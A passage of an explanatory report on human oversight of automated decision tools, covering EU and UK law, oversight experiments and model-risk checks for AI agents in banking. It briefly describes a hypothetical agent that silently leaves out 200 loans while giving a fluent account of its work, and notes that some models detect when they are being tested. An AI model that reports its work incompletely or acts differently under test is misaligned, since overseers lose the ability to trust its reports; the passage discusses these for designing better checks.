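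A high-risk system already in use on the starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring model for years without meeting Article 14. Lenders often refit their models to new data, and it is unclear how much refitting counts as a significant change. The Commission's draft refers lenders to the definition of a material change in the rules on bank capital.

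### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. All three exceptions require safeguards. For contract and consent, these must include at least the right to have a human step in, to give one's own view and to contest the decision.

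The obvious way around Article 22 is to have a person formally make a decision that a computer has effectively settled. The leading case on this, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

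The court had to decide whether the score itself could be a "decision". It reasoned that the word is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The score also had to affect the person significantly. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans to consumers with insufficient scores in almost all cases. A score is therefore a decision by the agency when a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way.

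The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank were treated as making a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it generally wouldn't know it. That would leave her without an explanation, much as Robodebt's recipients were.

Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, even if nobody has objected. The German court seriously doubted whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

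The judgment's reach depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how heavily lenders depend on the scores. They set no threshold for how much dependence is enough. A bank that refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores is clearly close to the facts of the case, but one that refuses 60 may not be. An agency may not know how heavily its customers depend on its scores, so its legal position can turn on practices it cannot see.

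### What counts as meaningful human involvement

In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions, lists mistaken assumptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). They include the assumptions that no automated decision takes place if a human supervises the system, and that the people operating a system have the authority to decide.

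A high rate of agreement with the tool is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the review is a formality, because the tool may usually be right. Better evidence comes from what else the reviewers looked at and what they did when the tool was wrong. Allegheny County's call workers overrode about a third of the flags they saw and could consult the caller's account and the family's records, so their involvement would probably count as meaningful. A clerk's involvement would be less likely to count if the clerk saw only a score and an "approve" button.

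Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The British text defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. Significant decisions of this kind were previously restricted, but the law now generally allows them if organisations tell people, let them comment, provide human intervention on request and allow a challenge. The old restriction survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender therefore has less reason than a German one to have a person review every refusal before it is issued, but must still have someone available to review refusals on request.

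### Three tools under both laws

Suppose a bank ranks loan applicants in a spreadsheet. It estimates each person's chance of default as

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)),

where *z* = −1 + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.03 × (income in thousands of euros).

For someone with one missed payment and an income of €40,000, *z* is −1 + 0.8 − 1.2 = −1.4, so *P* is about 20%. If the bank's credit committee chose the numbers 0.8 and 0.03 from experience, the spreadsheet follows rules written by people and is very probably not an AI system.

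Now suppose a computer found the same two numbers by fitting the formula to 50,000 past loans, a method called logistic regression. The workbook would look identical, but the fitted version learned from labelled examples, which the European Commission treats as machine learning. However, the Commission's guidelines exclude systems that improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". They also treat long use of a method as a sign that it is only basic data processing.

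A lender could read this as an exemption for every score based on regression. A narrower reading exempts only software that makes such calculations run faster. Courts seem more likely to accept the narrower reading, because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk and regression is a standard way to produce a credit score. The exemption clearly does not cover scores from more complex learned models, such as neural networks.

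Article 22 does not distinguish between the two versions. If the bank has money for 100 loans and 400 people apply, the ranking determines who gets one unless somebody intervenes. If a loan officer reviews the 20 applicants on each side of the cut-off, the bank still refuses 280 people whose cases nobody has considered. Those refusals are still automatic, even though the officer reviewed the other 40 cases.

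An engineering simulation such as the one for Sleipner's concrete base makes no decision about a person, so Article 22 does not apply. It is not an AI system either, because it solves equations that engineers chose, and using machine learning only to speed up the solution would not change that. If engineers replaced the simulation with a model that had learned to predict stresses from thousands of earlier runs, that model may well be an AI system. It would still be high-risk only if it had a listed use or fell under the rules for regulated products, and a tool that engineers use to design a product is not normally a component of that product.

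| Tool | AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR | Where the answer is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet with weights chosen by people | No oversight duty | Applies now if the ranking in effect decides; needs an exception and safeguards | How heavily staff rely on the ranking |
| Learned credit score | High-risk; Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 | Applies now on the same condition, possibly to the agency as well as the lender | Whether simple regression is AI; when an old score has changed significantly |
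| Engineering simulation | Normally no oversight duty | Does not apply | Learned models that replace the simulation or run inside a regulated product |

Of the three tools, the simulation has the weakest safeguards under these laws, though an error in it could kill people. Other rules, such as product standards and engineers' professional duties, may fill the gap. But an organisation that checks only the tools covered by the AI Act or Article 22 would not check a calculation like the one that led to the sinking of the Sleipner platform.

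### Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) disputes the assumption made so far, that a person who oversees a tool will improve its decisions. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight, including material on Allegheny County's screening tool. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score.

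He argues that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that relying on them anyway makes a poor tool look acceptable. The agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a human has the last word, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame a low-level employee who never had a realistic chance of catching the error. In *Green* (Hindi, 2025), a news item from his university, he adds that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

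Green would let an agency use an algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved a written justification for it. The agency would have to explain why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Such a review might have stopped Robodebt, because outsiders could have asked what happens to people who work for half the year. But the review would depend on agencies describing their algorithms honestly, and the officials behind Robodebt misdescribed their method to Cabinet.

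One reply is that the evidence is more mixed than Green allows. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child-welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, although its authors also ran an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations. In the randomized trial in Colorado, published after Green's article, child-protection teams with a risk score did better than teams without one. In lending, HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. These examples weaken the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they don't help an agency whose staff have only the score to go on.

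A second reply is that human oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Someone refused a loan may want to explain that the missed payment was a bank's mistake, and a person has to hear that explanation. This is a good defence of a right to challenge a decision, but a weaker one of routine review, where the applicant never speaks to the reviewer.

Green's objection also applies more strongly to Article 22 than to the AI Act. An organisation escapes Article 22's restriction by adding a meaningful reviewer, so it has a reason to add one whether or not that person improves anything. *OQ v Land Hessen* makes the restriction harder to escape but does not remove the incentive. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system remains high-risk even with a reviewer, and its provider must also meet separate requirements on matters such as data quality and accuracy. Article 14 treats oversight as a way to deal with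 the risks that remain. The Act still does not require evidence that overseers can catch errors, though this would be the easiest part of Green's proposal to add.

### Testing whether the overseers can do it

Commission researchers ran one of the largest tests of human oversight in lending and hiring. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

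The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it in line with their own preferences.

These participants already had much of what Article 14 requires. The researchers told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, the screen showed how each characteristic affected the recommendation, and they could reject the recommendation with a click. But they lacked a reason to reject it, because they earned more by choosing applicants who performed well, and the generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one (about 92% accuracy against 85%). In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to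 override the AI.

The experiment was artificial. The "applicants" had added up numbers or played a game about repaying money, and a few euros were at stake. A bank employee would be bound by anti-discrimination law and might face a customer's complaint, but would also have sales targets and a queue of cases, so it is hard to say whether real oversight would be better or worse.

In January 2025 the Commission's research centre published a fuller report on the experiment. The EU Policy Lab's summary of it, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the outcomes of decisions made with AI and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

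*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists and experiments as ways for an authority to check compliance. It notes that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when someone is sufficiently aware of automation bias. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but not that they would recognize a wrong score. Testing that requires an experiment in which someone shows staff wrong scores and counts how many they catch.

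Such a test needs to be fairly large. If a lender's staff catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88% (a 95% confidence interval). If they catch 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 64 to 76%. The authority would also have to count how often staff overrode correct scores, since staff who rejected every score would catch every error. It would have to set its own pass mark, because the AI Act does not provide one.

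## Generative AI and agents: which checks carry over and which do not

The checks that banks and engineers developed for conventional models mostly assume a tool that does one job in the same way until somebody decides to change it. Generative AI, which produces text, code or other content in response to open-ended requests, often doesn't fit that assumption, and AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little human direction, fit it even less. For example, a lender might plant 200 errors to test how well its staff supervise a tool that runs on another company's AI. The result applies to the tool as it was on the day of the test, but a month later the vendor may replace the AI, and staff may start using the tool for work the test never covered. Most of the checks are still useful, but people have to apply them to the task, the agent's records or the programs it writes, because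 they can learn little by examining the AI itself.

### One estimate from two tools

The bank in this example has 1,000 loans of $100,000 each. Its credit-loss model uses a 2% default rate and a 40% loss on each default to estimate a loss of $800,000.

Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent, "How much will we lose on these loans?" The agent searches the bank's files for a list of loans, looks up default rates, writes and runs a short program, and returns a figure with two pages of explanation. The figure may well be $800,000 too.

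In its February 2026 handbook, NASA distinguishes three uses of AI in modelling. The AI can be the model, supply inputs to a model, or automate part of the work of building and running one. The bank's agent could produce the loss estimate itself, read payslips and enter the incomes into the existing model, or write the code for a new conventional model. The old checks carry over best when the agent writes code, because the bank ends up with an ordinary program, and worst when the agent produces the estimate.

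NASA wants AI models that predict how a real system will behave to be treated much like other models, with allowance for their extra risks. It considers this approach less suitable for chatbots, note-takers and other generative tools that only support the modelling, and leaves those to evaluation methods from the AI field. An agent that estimates loan losses is hard to classify because it is generative AI used as a model. American bank supervisors exclude such agents from their guidance on models.

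| Check | Credit-loss model | AI agent asked for the same estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The designers set it once | Whoever writes the request sets it each time |
| Validated range | Types of loan and economic conditions compared with real losses | The tasks on which the bank has tested this version |
| Repeatable output | The same inputs give the same figure | The figure can change between runs and after an update |
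| Inspection of the formula | Anyone can read it | People can read the agent's code and log, but learn little from the AI's internal numbers |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare estimates with losses each year | Works the same way, but updates leave little data on each version |
| Independent review | Reviewers can demand the design and get it changed | Reviewers may lack the vendor's information, and the time to check everything |

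### Stated purpose

According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, effective model development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, which guides the choice of data, method and tests. A general-purpose AI system has no purpose narrow enough to guide those choices.

The analyst's question, for example, has at least three reasonable readings, each with a different correct answer. The expected loss over the next year is $800,000. Over three years, if 2% of the remaining borrowers default each year and nobody repays early, about 5.9% (1 − 0.98³) will default and the bank will lose about $2.35 million. If all the borrowers work for one employer and it closes, the loss is $40 million.

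The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a way to supply the missing purpose. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs, starts with the exact question that the AI will help to answer. The company then defines the "context of use", which covers what it will model, how it will use the output, and what other evidence it will consider. For the bank this might read, "Estimate the expected loss over the next 12 months on loans outstanding on 30 September, to set the loss reserve, alongside the existing model."

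The check therefore carries over, but the user has to do it instead of the developer, and it is easier to skip. Staff can use the same chat window to set a reserve and to get a rough figure for a meeting, and nothing prevents the rough figure from ending up in the accounts. For an agent, the statement must also cover permitted actions, because an agent with ledger access could post the reserve as well as estimate it.

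### Validated range

A reviewer can list the conditions under which the bank has compared its credit-loss model with real losses, such as loans below $200,000 and unemployment between 3% and 10%. If unemployment reaches 12%, the reviewer can see that the model is being used outside the range in which it was tested. The agent, by contrast, can take any sentence and any file it can open as input, and nobody has a scale for measuring how far one request is from another. This is a harder version of the softball problem, because there isn't even an agreed list of the ways two cases might differ.

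The bank can still test the agent on a large sample of tasks like the one it plans to assign, and treat those tasks as the range. General benchmark scores are a poor substitute. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models real tasks from their workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

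*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A bank that used the index to choose between them would have missed this difference. The tasks came from one small organisation, so the results provide little evidence about which model is better at estimating loan losses, which is a reason for the bank to run its own test.

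A good test needs data that was not used to train the AI. The FDA draft calls for test data that are independent of the data used in development. A bank that builds its own model can hold back some loans for this purpose, but it often cannot do the same with a vendor's AI. NASA points out that even "open" AI models often come without their training data. Suppose the bank gives the agent its records up to 2019 and asks for an estimate of losses in 2020. The agent's training text probably included accounts of the pandemic, so an accurate estimate may partly reflect those accounts rather than the bank's records. The bank could test the agent more fairly on its unpublished records, and most fairly on losses that have not happened yet.

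NASA calls the choice and preparation of data perhaps the most significant evidence about an AI model's credibility. It suggests showing that there was enough data to fit every adjustable number in the model, and that the data covered abnormal as well as normal conditions. It also suggests checking for coincidental patterns and for data so clean that the model cannot handle messy inputs later. A bank can provide this evidence for a network it trained itself, but usually not for a vendor's agent. It then has to look for symptoms of data problems, for example by giving the agent loan files with missing pages or figures from a recession.

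### Repeatable output

NASA defines repeatability as the ability to produce similar outputs from repeated simulations with identical inputs. The bank's formula meets this standard trivially. So does a simulation that uses random numbers, if the analyst starts it from the same seed each time.

HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that generative AI can give different responses to similar inputs. In an agent, a small early difference can grow. One run may take the 2% default rate from the bank's records, while another may use 3% from an industry report and produce a result of $1.2 million.

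The bank can measure this variation by making the same request many times, much as the FDA draft suggests repeatability studies to help quantify uncertainty. Rare failures need a lot of runs. If the agent goes badly wrong one time in 20, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 20 runs is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs. Close agreement between runs doesn't mean the answer is right either, because every run may have opened the same outdated file.

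A more reliable solution is to have the agent write a program, then run that program instead of the agent. Once people have reviewed the program, the bank can run it every month and get the same result from the same data. Reviewers can also test it on inputs with known answers, which would have exposed JPMorgan's wrong divisor. The bank loses the agent's flexibility but hardly needs it for a monthly calculation. This solution won't help with work that requires reading each case afresh, such as deciding whether a borrower's letter describes a temporary or permanent problem.

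It does protect the bank from changes the vendor makes. Many products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI that other companies build on, and its developer can update it at any time. In August 2026 the FDA asked how medical device makers could detect and respond to such updates. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, mentions contracts and technical controls. Another law firm, Katten, notes that makers may have to monitor both their own AI and the foundation model.

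A bank could ask its vendor for advance notice of updates and a period when both versions are available. It could then run both on the same loans and find out why the results differ, which JPMorgan failed to do when its new model halved the reported risk. The bank would need to know about an update because its earlier test results would no longer describe the tool it was using. This applies even if the update is an improvement, as it may well be. Claude Fable's average in Epoch's tests rose from 65% to about 82% between the October and November reports, although the tasks may not have been identical.

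### Inspection of the formula

Anyone who reads the credit-loss formula can see the 2% default rate and ask where it came from. A large AI model contains billions of numbers, and a reviewer can't pick out one that stands for the default rate. NASA accepts that reviewers may be unable to examine an AI model in detail, or the data behind it, which may make evaluation "difficult or impossible".

People who use large simulations can reply that they have worked with opaque tools for decades. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. He argued that many computer simulations are opaque to everyone because they involve too many steps for anyone to follow. Nobody could have traced by hand how forces passed through the 23,000 elements of the Sleipner simulation. NASA similarly compares AI to commercial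 modelling software whose inner workings customers cannot see.

People can supervise a calculation without following every step. Sleipner's engineers knew which equations their program was meant to solve, so they could have calculated the shear force on one wall independently. A trained network would have given them no short equation to work through, but they could still have checked its stresses against a hand calculation from basic mechanics, because the physics of the wall doesn't depend on the tool. A bank has no equivalent law for loan defaults, so it depends more on data.

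Opacity can also hide assumptions that were once easy to see. Engineers and banks sometimes train a network, called a surrogate, on the results of a slow simulation so that it can imitate the simulation quickly. NASA warns that a surrogate takes on all the assumptions and limits of the original and adds some of its own. If a bank trains one on 100,000 runs of a simulation in which borrowers default independently, the surrogate will reproduce that assumption, and nobody will find it by inspecting the network. Reviewers have to examine the original simulation as well.

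NASA subjects machine-learning surrogates that support critical decisions to the same credibility and risk reviews as other models. It also checks the size of the network, because a network that is too simple cannot reproduce the full range of results, and one that is too complex may learn coincidental patterns in its training data.

An agent is easier to inspect than a bare network in one respect, because it works by opening files, writing code and running commands, and the bank can log each step. A reviewer can find the 0.02 in the program and trace it to the document it came from. The intermediate results are worth checking because small error rates add up, as they do in a chain of spreadsheet formulas. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 67%. The true figure may be higher, since agents sometimes correct their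 own mistakes.

The log is better evidence than the agent's own explanation, which may leave out something that went wrong. Suppose the bank's agent cannot open a file containing 200 of the 1,000 loans. It calculates a loss of $640,000 from the other 800 and describes its method without mentioning the missing loans. A spreadsheet can also omit rows without warning, as Reinhart and Rogoff's did, but it does not come with two pages of fluent explanation that make the work look complete. The bank can catch the omission by comparing the number and total value of the loans in the calculation with its ledger. The bank's own software should compute both figures, because totals supplied by the agent may have the same gap.

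### Outcomes analysis

Reviewers can compare an agent's estimates with what later happened without knowing how it produced them, so this check works the same way for agents as for simulations, spreadsheets and risk models. However, a vendor can update the agent before reviewers have collected enough outcomes to judge it.

If a bank expects 2% of its 1,000 borrowers to default each year, it expects 20 defaults. It might investigate whenever there are 28 or more, which would happen by chance in about one year in 20 if the 2% estimate is right and defaults are independent. If the true rate is 3%, there will be 30 defaults on average, and the bank will detect the problem in about two years out of three.

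Now suppose the vendor updates the AI every three months and the bank wants to judge each version separately. In a quarter, the bank expects 5 defaults at the 2% rate and 7.5 at the 3% rate. With a threshold of 10 defaults, it would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time and detect the higher rate only 22% of the time. By the time it had collected enough evidence about one version, staff would be using another. Combining the results from several versions gives the bank more data, but it could then miss a bad version because the others were good.

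The bank can get faster feedback on parts of the task. If the agent reads incomes from payslips, an employee can check 100 of them the same day. The bank can also record the agent's estimates for a year without using them, as long as it doesn't change the version of the AI. In either case, the bank has to save each request, the version of the AI, the files it used and the answer. Otherwise it won't be able to tell why an estimate was wrong.

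Reviewers can also test the agent on old cases with known answers after every update. Some models show signs of detecting when they are being tested, which a spreadsheet cannot do, so good results on these cases are weaker evidence of what an agent will do in ordinary work.

### Independent review

For effective challenge, a bank can easily find a reviewer independent of the analyst who used the agent. Expertise is harder to find because the people who know how the AI was trained work for the vendor. The bank's reviewers also have little power over the vendor's product, but they can forbid a particular use, remove the agent's access to the ledger, or require a conventional estimate alongside the agent's figure.

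The FDA is considering a way for developers of foundation models used in medical devices to share technical information without giving it to every customer. According to Covington, developers could voluntarily file the information with the agency, and device makers could then refer to it with permission. Device makers would still have to evaluate the finished product. Such a file would help a regulator's experts more than the customer's own reviewers, and a developer with something to hide could choose not to submit one.

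Reviewers may also have too much to read. If the bank uses AI to double the number of changes it makes to its programs, the same reviewers will have half as much time for each change. They will also have twice as many faults to find, even if the share of faulty changes stays the same.

Other AI systems can do some of this reading, but systems trained in similar ways may make similar mistakes, so running them separately doesn't make them independent. The AI models in Hong's tests also preferred their own output to better human work. The bank can measure an AI reviewer's value by planting errors in programs and counting how many the reviewer finds.

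AI can greatly strengthen formal verification, in which someone states exactly what a program must do and a proof shows that it will do so for every input the statement covers. Such proofs used to require years of expert work. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic's AI, Claude, had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

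A separate program checks every step of such a proof, so people do not have to trust the AI that wrote it. They still have to read the statement the proof establishes, which can be much shorter than the code. A bank could require a proof that its program counts every loan exactly once. At JPMorgan, a proof could have exposed the wrong divisor if somebody had given the checker the intended formula.

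This is a very strong form of verification, but it doesn't provide validation. A proof could have shown that Robodebt's software correctly divided yearly pay by 26, but not that the result was a valid estimate of what someone earned in a given fortnight. The bank can prove that its program multiplies by 2%, but it needs evidence about borrowers to justify the 2%.

### Matching the checks to the risk

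No organisation can apply every check to every request. The FDA draft sets the amount of checking by "model risk", which combines ratings of model influence (how much the AI's output contributes to the decision compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious the result of a wrong decision would be). The FDA adapted the idea from ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. NASA's test of how critical a model is uses the same two considerations.

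In the FDA's first hypothetical example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. In its second, AI checks the amount of liquid in every vial of an injectable drug, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. The table's two rows on the bank's agent are based on the same reasoning.

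| Use of AI | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone decides who goes home | High | High | High |
| AI inspects vials; staff measure a sample | Low | High | Medium |
| Agent alone sets the bank's loss reserve | High | High | High |
| Agent's estimate supplements a separate model | Low | High | Medium |

If the evidence for the AI is too weak for the risk, the FDA draft allows a company to add other evidence, test more rigorously or improve the training data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the use. Adding other evidence will often be the cheapest option, and the easiest to carry out only on paper. Staff who measure vials get the same volume whatever the AI reported, but an analyst who sees the agent's $640,000 before making a separate estimate may move closer to that figure, as people did in the experiments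 on automation bias. The agent's influence would then be high, even though the bank's paperwork rated it low.

The FDA draft partly deals with this by telling companies to evaluate the performance of the "human-AI team" when a person is involved, rather than the AI alone. The European Union's AI Act does not require such a test.

The document remains a draft almost two years after the FDA published it. Drug Discovery News listed it as "still pending finalization" in 2026, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The FDA has since added *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, dated January 2026, to the list in its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Its drug centre also plans guidance on checking AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical studies, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety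 report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). The timetable is uncertain. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left.

The draft also suits conventional machine learning better than agents. It notes that regulators typically assess "locked" results, which an AI model produced at one point in time, but it asks for continued monitoring where a company keeps using the AI, as in manufacturing. In August 2026, a different part of the FDA addressed generative AI in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not set policy. It again uses two scales, one for the consequence of relying on a wrong output and one that ranges from giving information to acting without a person.

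The second scale is more useful for an agent than the older idea of influence. Other evidence can reduce an AI's influence only if somebody considers it before the decision takes effect. Once an agent can post the reserve to the ledger, the bank may learn of a mistake from its separate model only afterwards. Covington notes that the paper does not explain how much testing each level of risk would need. The paper proposes no separate rules for agents but asks whether they need additional oversight, one of 26 questions counted by Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The comment period ended on 19 October, and RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators were still discussing suitable rules that month.

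For testing before release, the FDA suggests a "competency assessment" inspired by how doctors train and qualify. The developer would first test the AI outside the clinic and then confirm its performance in clinical use. This is a sensible approach for a tool with no fixed list of inputs, because medical examiners cannot test a doctor on every possible patient either. The comparison is weaker after the examination, because a vendor can replace an AI model in a day, whereas a doctor's abilities rarely change overnight. People also have long experience of what a medical qualification implies about a doctor's other abilities, while Epoch's results suggest that a good score on general benchmarks is a much less reliable guide to what else an AI can do.

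The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards were stronger. That would suit tasks whose errors soon become visible. A bank could let an agent read payslips under close supervision and stop using it within days if it made too many mistakes. This would not work for the loss estimate, because the bank would have set its reserve long before it learned how many borrowers had defaulted.
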